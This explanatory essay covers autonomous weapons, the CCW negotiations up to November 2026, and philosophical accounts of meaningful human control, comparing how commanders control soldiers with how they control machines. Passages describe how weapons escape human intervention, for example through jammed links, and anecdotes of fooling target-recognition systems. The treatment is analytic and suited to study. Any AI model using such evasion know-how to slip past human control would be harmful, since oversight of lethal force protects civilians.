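# Human control of autonomous weapons, and the objection that soldiers cannot be fully controlled either

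## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Governments, armed forces and campaign groups have argued over such weapons in United Nations meetings for more than a decade, and much of the argument concerns the demand that humans stay in control of the use of force. Critics hold that nobody can control a machine that picks its own targets. Defenders often answer that nobody fully controls a soldier either, and that armies still send soldiers into battle.

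### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress. The usual starting point is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) The department wrote this definition in 2012 and kept it nearly word for word when it revised the directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision removed the word "human" before "operator".

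Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what its operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A fairly simple weapon from the 1990s can count as autonomous, while a drone built with modern AI does not if a person picks every target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

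It is unclear how broadly the term "group" applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the targets the operator chose or have started selecting their own.

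Outside the Pentagon, people mostly talk about where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions, from finding a target to firing at it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sits at a ground station, watches the video feed, picks the target and releases the missile. The missile may steer itself for the last few seconds, but it steers towards the target the crew chose.

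A weapon with a human on the loop can attack without approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and other navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar detects an object, the computer calculates whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does, all within seconds. A sailor can switch it off, though there may be little time to decide. Before the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense expressly allowed supervised weapons like this to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It did not allow them to select human beings as targets.

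When a human is out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or supervises it after activation. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

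The two vocabularies don't fully match. The Congressional Research Service equates the American definition with "human out of the loop", but the 2023 text, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted when it took effect, explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them. By this wording the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, and a ban on everything the definition covers would include guns that navies have carried for decades. When a state says it opposes or supports "autonomous weapons", its position depends on which definition it is using.

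A weapon's place on this scale also depends as much on orders as on engineering, so the same drone could go from semi-autonomous to autonomous with no change to its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to Just Security, however, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack.

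### What armies are using in late 2026

That makes it hard for outsiders to establish what is happening in current wars. An investigator who recovers a crashed drone may learn what its software could do and still not know whether a person had picked the target.

The firmest evidence is for weapons that can complete an attack on their own after a person has chosen the target. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link and use onboard image recognition to identify and prioritise targets. The American Switchblade 600 can likewise keep pursuing a selected target if it loses its connection. Defensive guns like the Phalanx are also openly in service, and their function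 is undisputed.

Evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets in an offensive is weaker. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. That account comes from one side in the war, about its enemy's equipment. In an older case, a 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted with full autonomy. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

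Campaigners and journalists now treat such use as a fact. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition campaigning for a treaty, states that autonomous weapons are being deployed in Ukraine. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The News International, says their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East is causing alarm, but does not identify particular weapons. Some of this is probably right, at least for Ukraine. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and a drone that needs a person's approval is useless without that link, so both sides have a strong reason to do without approval. But the public evidence does not confirm the reports.

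Stop Killer Robots distinguishes autonomous weapons from "military AI more broadly", which reports have linked to civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Software that helps a headquarters find or rank targets is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition if a person still selects the target, but it raises some of the same worries about how much that person is really deciding.

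The United States has not said publicly whether it fields fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security takes the directive to mean that the country currently authorises none, and knows of no report to the contrary. But American policy does not forbid them outright. *CSIS's DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from a Washington think tank, noted before the 2023 revision that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Developers must instead pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

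The policy is also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, with a further review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

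### The rules any attacker must follow

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon the attacker uses. Two of its rules come up often in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property, and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a market. Distinction allows the commander to target the truck but not the shoppers. Proportionality also requires the commander to weigh how many shoppers the explosion would probably kill against the military value of destroying the truck, and no formula converts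 one into the other. The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time, so an attack that kills civilians by mistake is not automatically a crime.

### How "human control" became the demand

Neither rule mentions human control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal. It called on the British government to insist on meaningful human control over individual attacks. This demand moved attention from how advanced a machine is to what the people around it know and do. It also left "meaningful" undefined, and lawyers and philosophers have since offered several accounts of what the word requires.

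In the same year, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to take up the subject. Expert meetings followed, and in 2016 the states set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

Governments settled on different wording. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in 2016 it told other states that it had deliberately left the phrase flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists this alongside the British wording, which keeps "meaningful human control" but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The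 later formula in the CCW talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", seems to combine these positions. Supporters of a treaty keep the word "control". States that dislike a fixed standard get "judgement" and "context-appropriate", which leaves room for less supervision of a gun defending a ship at sea than of a drone over a city. As a result, two governments can accept the whole phrase and still disagree about nearly every weapon.

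By September 2025, 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, the "rolling text", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group had two more sessions in 2026. Its task was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The talks produced an agreed text in early September 2026, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva that November, was to decide what to do with it.

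### The Review Conference of November 2026

A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on that side, but its figure includes states "open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so it probably overstates the number that would push for one. The UN secretary-general, the pope and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also called for binding rules. Midway through the week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once.

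The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Supporters of a treaty replied that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single state could block a proposal that a large majority supported.

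The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Delegates gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". One diplomat from the pro-treaty camp told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law.

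The group's new instructions are a small advance on its previous ones. The experts may now draft an instrument rather than elements of one, but its legal force is still undecided. Some observers and former officers already want states to consider a separate process outside the CCW, where no single government could block the outcome.

### The claim and the reply

Beneath the diplomacy lies an argument that is simple to write down. In its strictest form, the case against autonomous weapons runs:

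1. People may use a weapon only if it is under human control.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot be under human control.
3. Therefore people may not use autonomous weapons.

The comparison with soldiers gives this reply:

4. No commander has full control over armed soldiers.
5. Armies may nevertheless use armed soldiers.
6. Therefore full control cannot be what makes the use of armed force acceptable.

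In both arguments, the conclusion follows from the premises, though the reply assumes that the same standard applies to soldiers and weapons. But both arguments can be sound, because the claim is about "control" and the reply is about "full control". A critic who never asked for full control can accept everything in the reply and still oppose the weapons. The reply counts against the claim only if it leads to a further conclusion, and there are at least three it might lead to.

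The objection that soldiers cannot be fully controlled either might show that the required standard is less than full control. Commanders evidently have enough control over their troops to satisfy the law and most people's consciences, and perhaps machines need to meet only that standard. Whether they can is then mostly a factual question, and they could still fail to meet it.

A more radical reading is that control is the wrong standard. On this view, people tolerate soldiers for some other reason, such as that they obey the law often enough or that a court can punish them when they don't, and weapons should face the same test. This reading rejects the claim's first premise, but defenders must still say what the test is and show that autonomous weapons pass it.

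The comparison with soldiers might instead show only that the two kinds of control differ. Commanders control soldiers through orders, training and discipline, and rely on them to understand what is wanted. Machines are controlled through design, testing, and limits on where and how long they operate. If these methods are different enough, armies' ability to manage with imperfect control over people is weak evidence about what they can safely accept from machines. In that case the objection does little to defend autonomous weapons, though its premises are true.

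## What it means to control a weapon and to control a soldier

"Control" refers to several different relationships, and both sides in this argument switch between them. Bryant Walker Smith (2016) distinguishes the main ones in *Controlling Humans and Machines*. To control something can mean to check it, by holding it back or keeping it within limits, or to commandeer it, by taking it over and steering it. A person can control an actor, such as a soldier or a drone, or an action, such as a single shot. A person can also have the ability to control something without exercising it, like a driver who could brake but is looking at a phone.

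Smith, a law professor, came to the problem through traffic law. Two road treaties require drivers to be able at all times to "control their vehicles or guide their animals". When carmakers began to automate driving, some European governments worried that a car that steers itself would break this rule. States eventually amended one of the treaties so that control no longer requires steering. A driver now counts as able to control the car if he or she can override the system or switch it off, and even that isn't required if the system meets international technical regulations.

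A soldier directs a rifle, which does nothing until someone aims it and pulls the trigger. A commander mostly restrains soldiers, who do a great deal that nobody has specifically told them to do. Autonomy makes controlling a weapon more like controlling a soldier. Once the weapon is in the air, the crew relies on limits it set earlier and perhaps on the ability to call the weapon off. A critic who calls such a weapon uncontrolled may mean only that nobody is directing each thing it does, which is equally true of a soldier on patrol. The critic may instead mean that nobody can restrain it, which is a more serious charge but is false of some autonomous weapons.

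Smith places meaningful human control somewhere between checking and commandeering. A person must do more than fail to stop an attack, but need not have the only say, because a machine could also be able to block it. Software that stopped a weapon from firing at a hospital would reduce the soldier's control but protect the patients. Smith worries that general enthusiasm for human control could get in the way of such devices. The US Air Force set a precedent early in the Cold War, when it resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because they might make the weapons harder to use in a war.

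### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36's original 2013 proposal had three requirements. The operator and the people who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

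*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, gave a fuller version. It added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, that someone must act while the information is still relevant, and that there should be a way to intervene in time, though another system may do this instead of a person. Roff and Moyes insist that a person exercise this control over each attack, at the tactical level. A general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a weapon must not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins, and that a single attack can hit several targets.

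The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, set out stricter minimum standards in 2014. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. They must also have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely accidental effects, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

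Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that armies have never fought this way. Commanders have lacked a complete view of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult", and nobody can call back a stone that has left the sling. They looked instead at how people use weapons now, from soldiers storming a building to fighter pilots who fire at aircraft they know only from their sensors. From these cases they drew three components:

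- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

This is looser than ICRAC's list, but it still excludes some cases in which a human fires the weapon. Suppose a person alone in a room must press a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person does not know what they are firing at or why, and so has not made an informed decision.

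The weakness of this approach is that it takes current practice as its standard. Horowitz and Scharre think any definition that condemns weapons in uncontroversial use is impractical, so their account could hardly show that armies already exercise too little control. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far current practice should set the standard for the future.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven derived two conditions for human control over a machine from a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people have "guidance control" over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved, which can include plain facts such as "this object is a tank". The second, tracing, requires that someone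 be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires and are too inflexible to adjust to morally important features of their surroundings.

Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, answers with the example of a thermostat that he sets to keep his office at 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition, who may fall ill if the room is cold, is coming to visit. Wood now has a moral reason to turn up the heat, which the thermostat cannot register. If he forgets to change the setting, he has neglected a duty, but the thermostat was still under his control. He adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because it applies to the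 people who use them.

The thermostat is a good objection to demanding tracking from the device alone, because no rifle or bomb could meet that demand. The objection is weaker if the demand applies to the person and the device together. A rifle cannot respond to a man raising his hands in surrender, but the soldier holding it is supposed to notice and lower the barrel. When a weapon picks its targets after launch, nobody can respond to a surrender until the weapon has finished. Much of the disagreement over human control is about whether it matters that nobody can intervene during that time.

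Wood holds that it need not, because people can establish control before launch through two kinds of limit. Operational constraints restrict where, when and with what equipment the weapon operates. For example, a drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tower block, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Targeting parameters are the features an object must have before the weapon attacks it. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars by radar, sound and vibration, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when farmers and builders have gone home, or also require a camera match. The more the crew narrows the possible results, the more the weapon becomes an extension of the crew's will. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues that machines have only "bounded autonomy",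 just as people have only bounded rationality, and that these bounds make human control possible.

Wood contrasts weapons of this kind with software that recommends targets to a human analyst. An analyst who defers to the software leaves the judgement to it, even though a human formally approves every strike. On this view, a person in the loop may have less control than a crew that can no longer reach the weapon it has launched.

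On Wood's account, a weapon can be under meaningful human control while its user behaves criminally. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is exercising it with gross negligence. In Smith's terms, this makes control an ability that people can have without using it well. The view is coherent, but Article 36 wanted the phrase "meaningful human control" to help separate acceptable attacks from unacceptable ones, and Wood leaves most of that task to existing rules, such as distinction. He also assumes that users act in good faith, and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

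The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that any single formula will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), begin with what a human is there for, and find three roles. The person should be a "fail-safe actor", who catches errors that would otherwise kill civilians. The person should be an "accountability attractor", placed so that a court could fairly hold someone criminally responsible. And as a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, and not an artefact, takes decisions about people's lives. How much control these roles require varies with the weapon and the place, so they set out five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

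1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can call it off.
5. A program does all of this without further human involvement, following goals that people set beforehand.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is level one or two. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules. Level four is enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming shells and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting. Level three might be enough for attacks on people in deserts or on the high seas, where there are no civilians. Level five is ruled out unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the targeting decision is still reliably the operator's. Like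 Wood, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept control in advance, but they treat it as a narrow exception, while Wood treats it as the normal case.

### How armies control people

An army's control over its soldiers starts before anyone gives an order. Recruiters turn away applicants who fail medical, aptitude or background checks, and soldiers usually have to pass a further selection course for jobs done far from supervision, such as sniping. Training then makes some behaviour automatic, like clearing a jammed rifle, and drills soldiers in what they may and may not shoot at. It also gives instructors months to see how each recruit behaves when tired or frightened.

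Orders tell soldiers what to do on a particular occasion. Rules of engagement tell them when they may use force, against whom, and how much. These rules are often tighter than the law. A checkpoint guard may have to shout, signal and fire a warning shot before shooting at an approaching car. Rules of engagement can also restrict equipment. An early version of the British Brimstone missile searched for its own targets. This was incompatible with the rules for the campaign in Afghanistan, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, and the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

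Senior commanders supervise soldiers less directly than junior ones do. A squad leader is often near enough to see and shout at everyone in the squad, while a brigade commander relies on reports that may be late, incomplete or wrong. Discipline partly makes up for gaps in supervision. Unlike nearly all civilian employees, soldiers commit a criminal offence if they disobey a lawful order. Punishment cannot undo the disobedience, but the prospect of it can deter soldiers beforehand.

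Many Western armies deliberately leave soldiers a good deal of discretion within their systems of control. Under mission command, the superior states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the Australian version, in which the commander's intent sets out the operation's purpose, method and end state, and orders follow the principle of "what not how". Australian doctrine requires subordinates to use their initiative rather than merely permitting it.

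Suppose a lieutenant has orders to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn and to leave the bridge standing. She learns that the enemy is heading for an unguarded ford two kilometres away. If she were strictly following a detailed plan, she might stay at the bridge and ask for instructions. Under mission command, she should move to the ford, tell her superior when she can, and still leave the bridge standing. Her commander has given up control over her movements to keep control over the outcome, because the enemy would cross while she waited for permission.

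A subordinate's freedom is limited, because the commander's intent comes with constraints and the superior is supposed to monitor progress. Australian doctrine also separates command from control. Command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. Hepworth and colleagues use this distinction to argue that "control" is the wrong word for a relationship built on delegation, and they propose "meaningful human command" as a standard for machines as well. Armies also differ in how closely they follow their own doctrine. NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy, but its members apply it quite differently.

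### Five points of comparison

Commanders have some means of control over both soldiers and autonomous weapons at every stage, though the means are seldom the same.

| | Soldier | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing behaviour | Training record, personal acquaintance, shared judgement | Test results, knowledge of sensors and software |
| Directing it | Orders, commander's intent, rules of engagement | Target type, area, time limit, sensor settings |
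| Stopping it | A new order, or the soldier's own decision | A recall signal, a timer, limited fuel |
| Correcting it afterwards | Retraining, reassignment, punishment | New software, tighter limits, withdrawal from service |
| Answering for harm | The soldier, and sometimes the commander | Whoever designed, approved, launched or supervised it |

Foresight matters most, because a commander who cannot predict what an order will lead to has little control over the result. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, defines control in a way that fits soldiers and machines equally well. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. The outcome can be a matter of probability, so the definition does not require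 certainty.

The difficulty lies in the words "relevantly similar". The commander has to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think she loses this confidence when opposing soldiers and machines are reacting to one another in a crowded place. That is true of soldiers too. But a commander can often guess what a sergeant she knows will do in a situation neither of them expected, because it will be roughly what she would do herself. Her knowledge of a machine comes from tests. It may be more exact than anything she knows about the sergeant within the tested conditions, and nearly worthless outside them. Software can also make errors that no sergeant would make. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software, for example, have got it to mistake school buses for ostriches.

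Whether a weapon or a soldier is easier to direct depends on how completely the commander can describe the task. A weapon told to search one grid square for one type of radar will not abandon the search out of boredom or anger, and it does not need to know why the radar matters. A soldier can work from an incomplete instruction because he can use its purpose to fill the gaps. British doctrine, quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". That fairly describes a good corporal, but Amoroso and Tamburrini judged in 2021 that no existing or foreseeable weapon met the definition.

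Hepworth and colleagues report a similar conclusion from an earlier study of mission command, which found that machines could accept risk and be competent, could partly handle intent, orders and initiative, and could not take part in mutual trust. A commander may have confidence in a machine that has none in her. The lack of mutual trust matters because mission command depends on subordinates who report bad news and expect their superior to back them when an honest decision goes wrong.

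Both soldiers and weapons can be hard to stop once they have been sent out. Recalling either requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. Designers can give a weapon a timer or a self-destruct mechanism that works without a link, and there is no good equivalent for a soldier. But a soldier who sees children come out of the target building can stop without an order, while a weapon can do so only if someone anticipated children and gave it sensors that can detect them.

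Machines are easier than soldiers to correct after the event in one respect. Once engineers have found a fault, they can remove it from every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers person by person, and the training may not last. But engineers have to find the fault first, and changing the software can introduce new ones. Punishment cannot deter a machine, so the threat of a court martial has to influence the people involved with the weapon instead.

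A soldier who commits a war crime can stand trial, and a superior who had "effective control", which in law means the material ability to prevent or punish the crime, may be liable too. A weapon can't stand trial, so the designer, the officer who approved it and the crew who launched it must answer for what it does. But they may each say, truthfully, that they neither intended nor foresaw the result.

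### Ordinary warfare as a test

Some everyday military practices already fail the stricter accounts of control. The simplest example is the anti-tank mine, which is arguably an autonomous weapon by the American definition. An engineer buries it and leaves, and it attacks any heavy vehicle that drives over it. It fails ICRAC's standards completely because nobody is watching or able to abort the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule against level five seems to exclude most minefields as well. Roff and Moyes require that people act on information that is still relevant. By that standard, a mine laid last night on a road that only tanks use may pass, but the same mine fails a month later if refugees have started using the road.

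Wood argues that if control had to continue up to the moment of the explosion, laying anti-tank mines and firing long-range artillery would be inherently wrong, which they clearly aren't. This is persuasive for artillery, where the interval is seconds or minutes, but less so for mines in general. More than 150 states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing civilians for years after the people who laid them have left. Since practice on mines is divided, an appeal to what everyone accepts can't settle much.

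A loitering munition shortens the interval but widens the area. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, can search for up to nine hours. In that time, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the enemy might move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital, and the weapon would attack it there. They therefore count the Harpy NG as a failure of control. Smith shows that the Harpy can be described equally well as a machine that starts attacks on radars or as one that restrains an attack a person has already started on the whole area, by sparing everything except radars. Because the flight and the explosion are the same in both descriptions, Article 36's requirement of a positive human action doesn't decide the case. The answer depends instead on how much the crew knew and how long it stayed true. A crew that limited the search to twenty minutes over open sea could satisfy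 Horowitz and Scharre, and probably Wood. A nine-hour search over a populated district would be much harder to justify by either standard.

Piloted aircraft can have this problem too, as Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, showed in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog. Her example is an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommendation of which weapons to use. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, the computer indicates the best moment to drop them, and the pilot presses the release. The bombs then steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or works out whether the attack is legal.

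This fails ICRAC's standards and is uncomfortably similar to the case of the person in the room with the light. Roff and Moyes say that pressing a button at a computer's prompting "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not substantive human control. The pilot has that awareness only if reading a briefing is enough to provide it.

Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that critics are looking for control in the wrong place. The paper draws on NATO doctrine and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how the alliance chooses its targets. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, first sets the aims, the restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets. A six-phase cycle follows. The commander turns the political aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse possible targets, vet and validate them, and rank them by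 priority. They match each target to a means of attack, which need not be a bomb or even lethal. The commander then approves the plan and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. By the time the pilot takes off, lawyers, analysts and commanders have made most of the decisions that matter, and control is spread among all of them.

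Other work supports this wider view. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that has studied civilian casualties in recent wars, found that focusing on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants, and considers the roles of the developers and the campaign planner as well as the operator.

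Seen this way, the bombing satisfies most of the accounts. Article 36's information requirement already covers the people who plan an attack as well as the operator, and Horowitz and Scharre discuss an almost identical case and approve it. But distributed control cannot excuse every attack that planners approve. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch government proposal that would have placed human control at the planning stage. Planning can provide control over an attack on a fixed target that staff have studied for weeks, because the compound will still be at those coordinates tonight. It provides much less when the weapon has to find targets that nobody has identified yet. Even at the compound, a bus full of civilians could pull up at the gate after the last reconnaissance photograph without the pilot above the clouds knowing.

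A sniper who has lost radio contact is the reverse case. He can see the target, has time to think, decides for himself and can stand trial afterwards. Apart from the second or so when the bullet is in flight, he meets even ICRAC's requirements for human control. His commander meets almost none of them, because she cannot see what he sees or call him off and is relying entirely on instructions she gave the day before. If the sniper is treated as the program, she is at level five on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale.

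The accounts require some person to control the attack, and the sniper is a person, so his case does not show that armies accept level five in practice and that the accounts are therefore too strict. Roff and Moyes explicitly place the control they want at the tactical level, where the sniper operates. In Smith's terms, the commander has weak control over an actor who has strong control over the action. If a machine that selects its own targets replaces the sniper, the commander's position hardly changes, but nobody is left in the sniper's position. Defenders of autonomous weapons can still argue, as Wood does, that a person in that position is unnecessary, but the sniper example alone does not support that conclusion.

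A military dog makes a better comparison, because it chooses some of its own movements and doesn't understand the law. Roff makes a similar comparison between autonomous weapons, at least in the near term, and the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and detect divers. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly can be guilty of dereliction of duty, so there is a person to hold accountable even though the animal's behaviour was its own.

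Suppose a handler releases a patrol dog at a man running from a checkpoint. The handler has picked the target, can see what is happening and can call the dog off, so nearly every account would count this as control. The dog doesn't respond to moral reasons, but the handler does, and is close enough for that responsiveness to count. Now suppose the handler sends the dog into a dark building to bite whoever it finds. The dog selects its own target, out of the handler's sight and perhaps out of earshot. Wood could still call this control if the handler has good grounds to think that only enemy fighters are inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini, if they treated the dog as a weapon, could not, unless searching one building is brief and confined enough to fall within their exception.

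## The argument that autonomous weapons cannot be controlled

People can control a weapon by knowing beforehand roughly what it will do, or by correcting it while it does it. A gunner cannot call back a shell but knows more or less where it will land. A handler cannot predict every move of a patrol dog but can call it off. The best case against autonomous weapons is that they can take away both kinds of control at once. It has four premises:

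1. A weapon that has learned to recognise targets from examples behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike those examples, and an enemy will try to create such conditions.
2. Enemies jam radio links, and machines act faster than people, so nobody can intervene.
3. Nobody can read the inner workings of a learned system, so its makers depend on tests, which cannot cover every case.
4. Opposing autonomous systems react to each other in ways that neither side designed.

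Jamming and speed prevent a crew from intervening, while the other three premises concern whether it can predict what its weapon will do. The argument needs both kinds of premise, because a crew that can predict the weapon's behavior well enough does not need a radio link, and one that can stop the weapon in time can tolerate some unexpected behavior.

### Unfamiliar conditions

To build a target recogniser by machine learning, engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function that can contain millions of adjustable numbers. They show it a large set of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then measure how often the network is wrong on images they kept out of the training. This error rate is a good guide to how the network will do on more images of the same kind, but a poor guide to how it will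 do on other kinds, because the training never settled what it should do with them.

Suppose a network mislabels 1 per cent of test images, and that in battle four-fifths of the scenes it processes resemble those images and one-fifth do not. Its overall error rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × *x*, where *x* is its error rate on the unfamiliar scenes. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.8 and 20.8 per cent, and more testing on familiar images would not narrow that range.

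In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that engineers had trained to find a missile in images taken at an oblique angle. When they gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. The false confidence may be worse than the errors, because it would defeat one obvious safeguard, which is to program a weapon not to fire when its confidence estimate is low. This was a single program, and a network trained today on more varied images would probably cope with a change of angle. But an enemy can keep looking for other gaps in the training.

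In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it for several days. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot without being noticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

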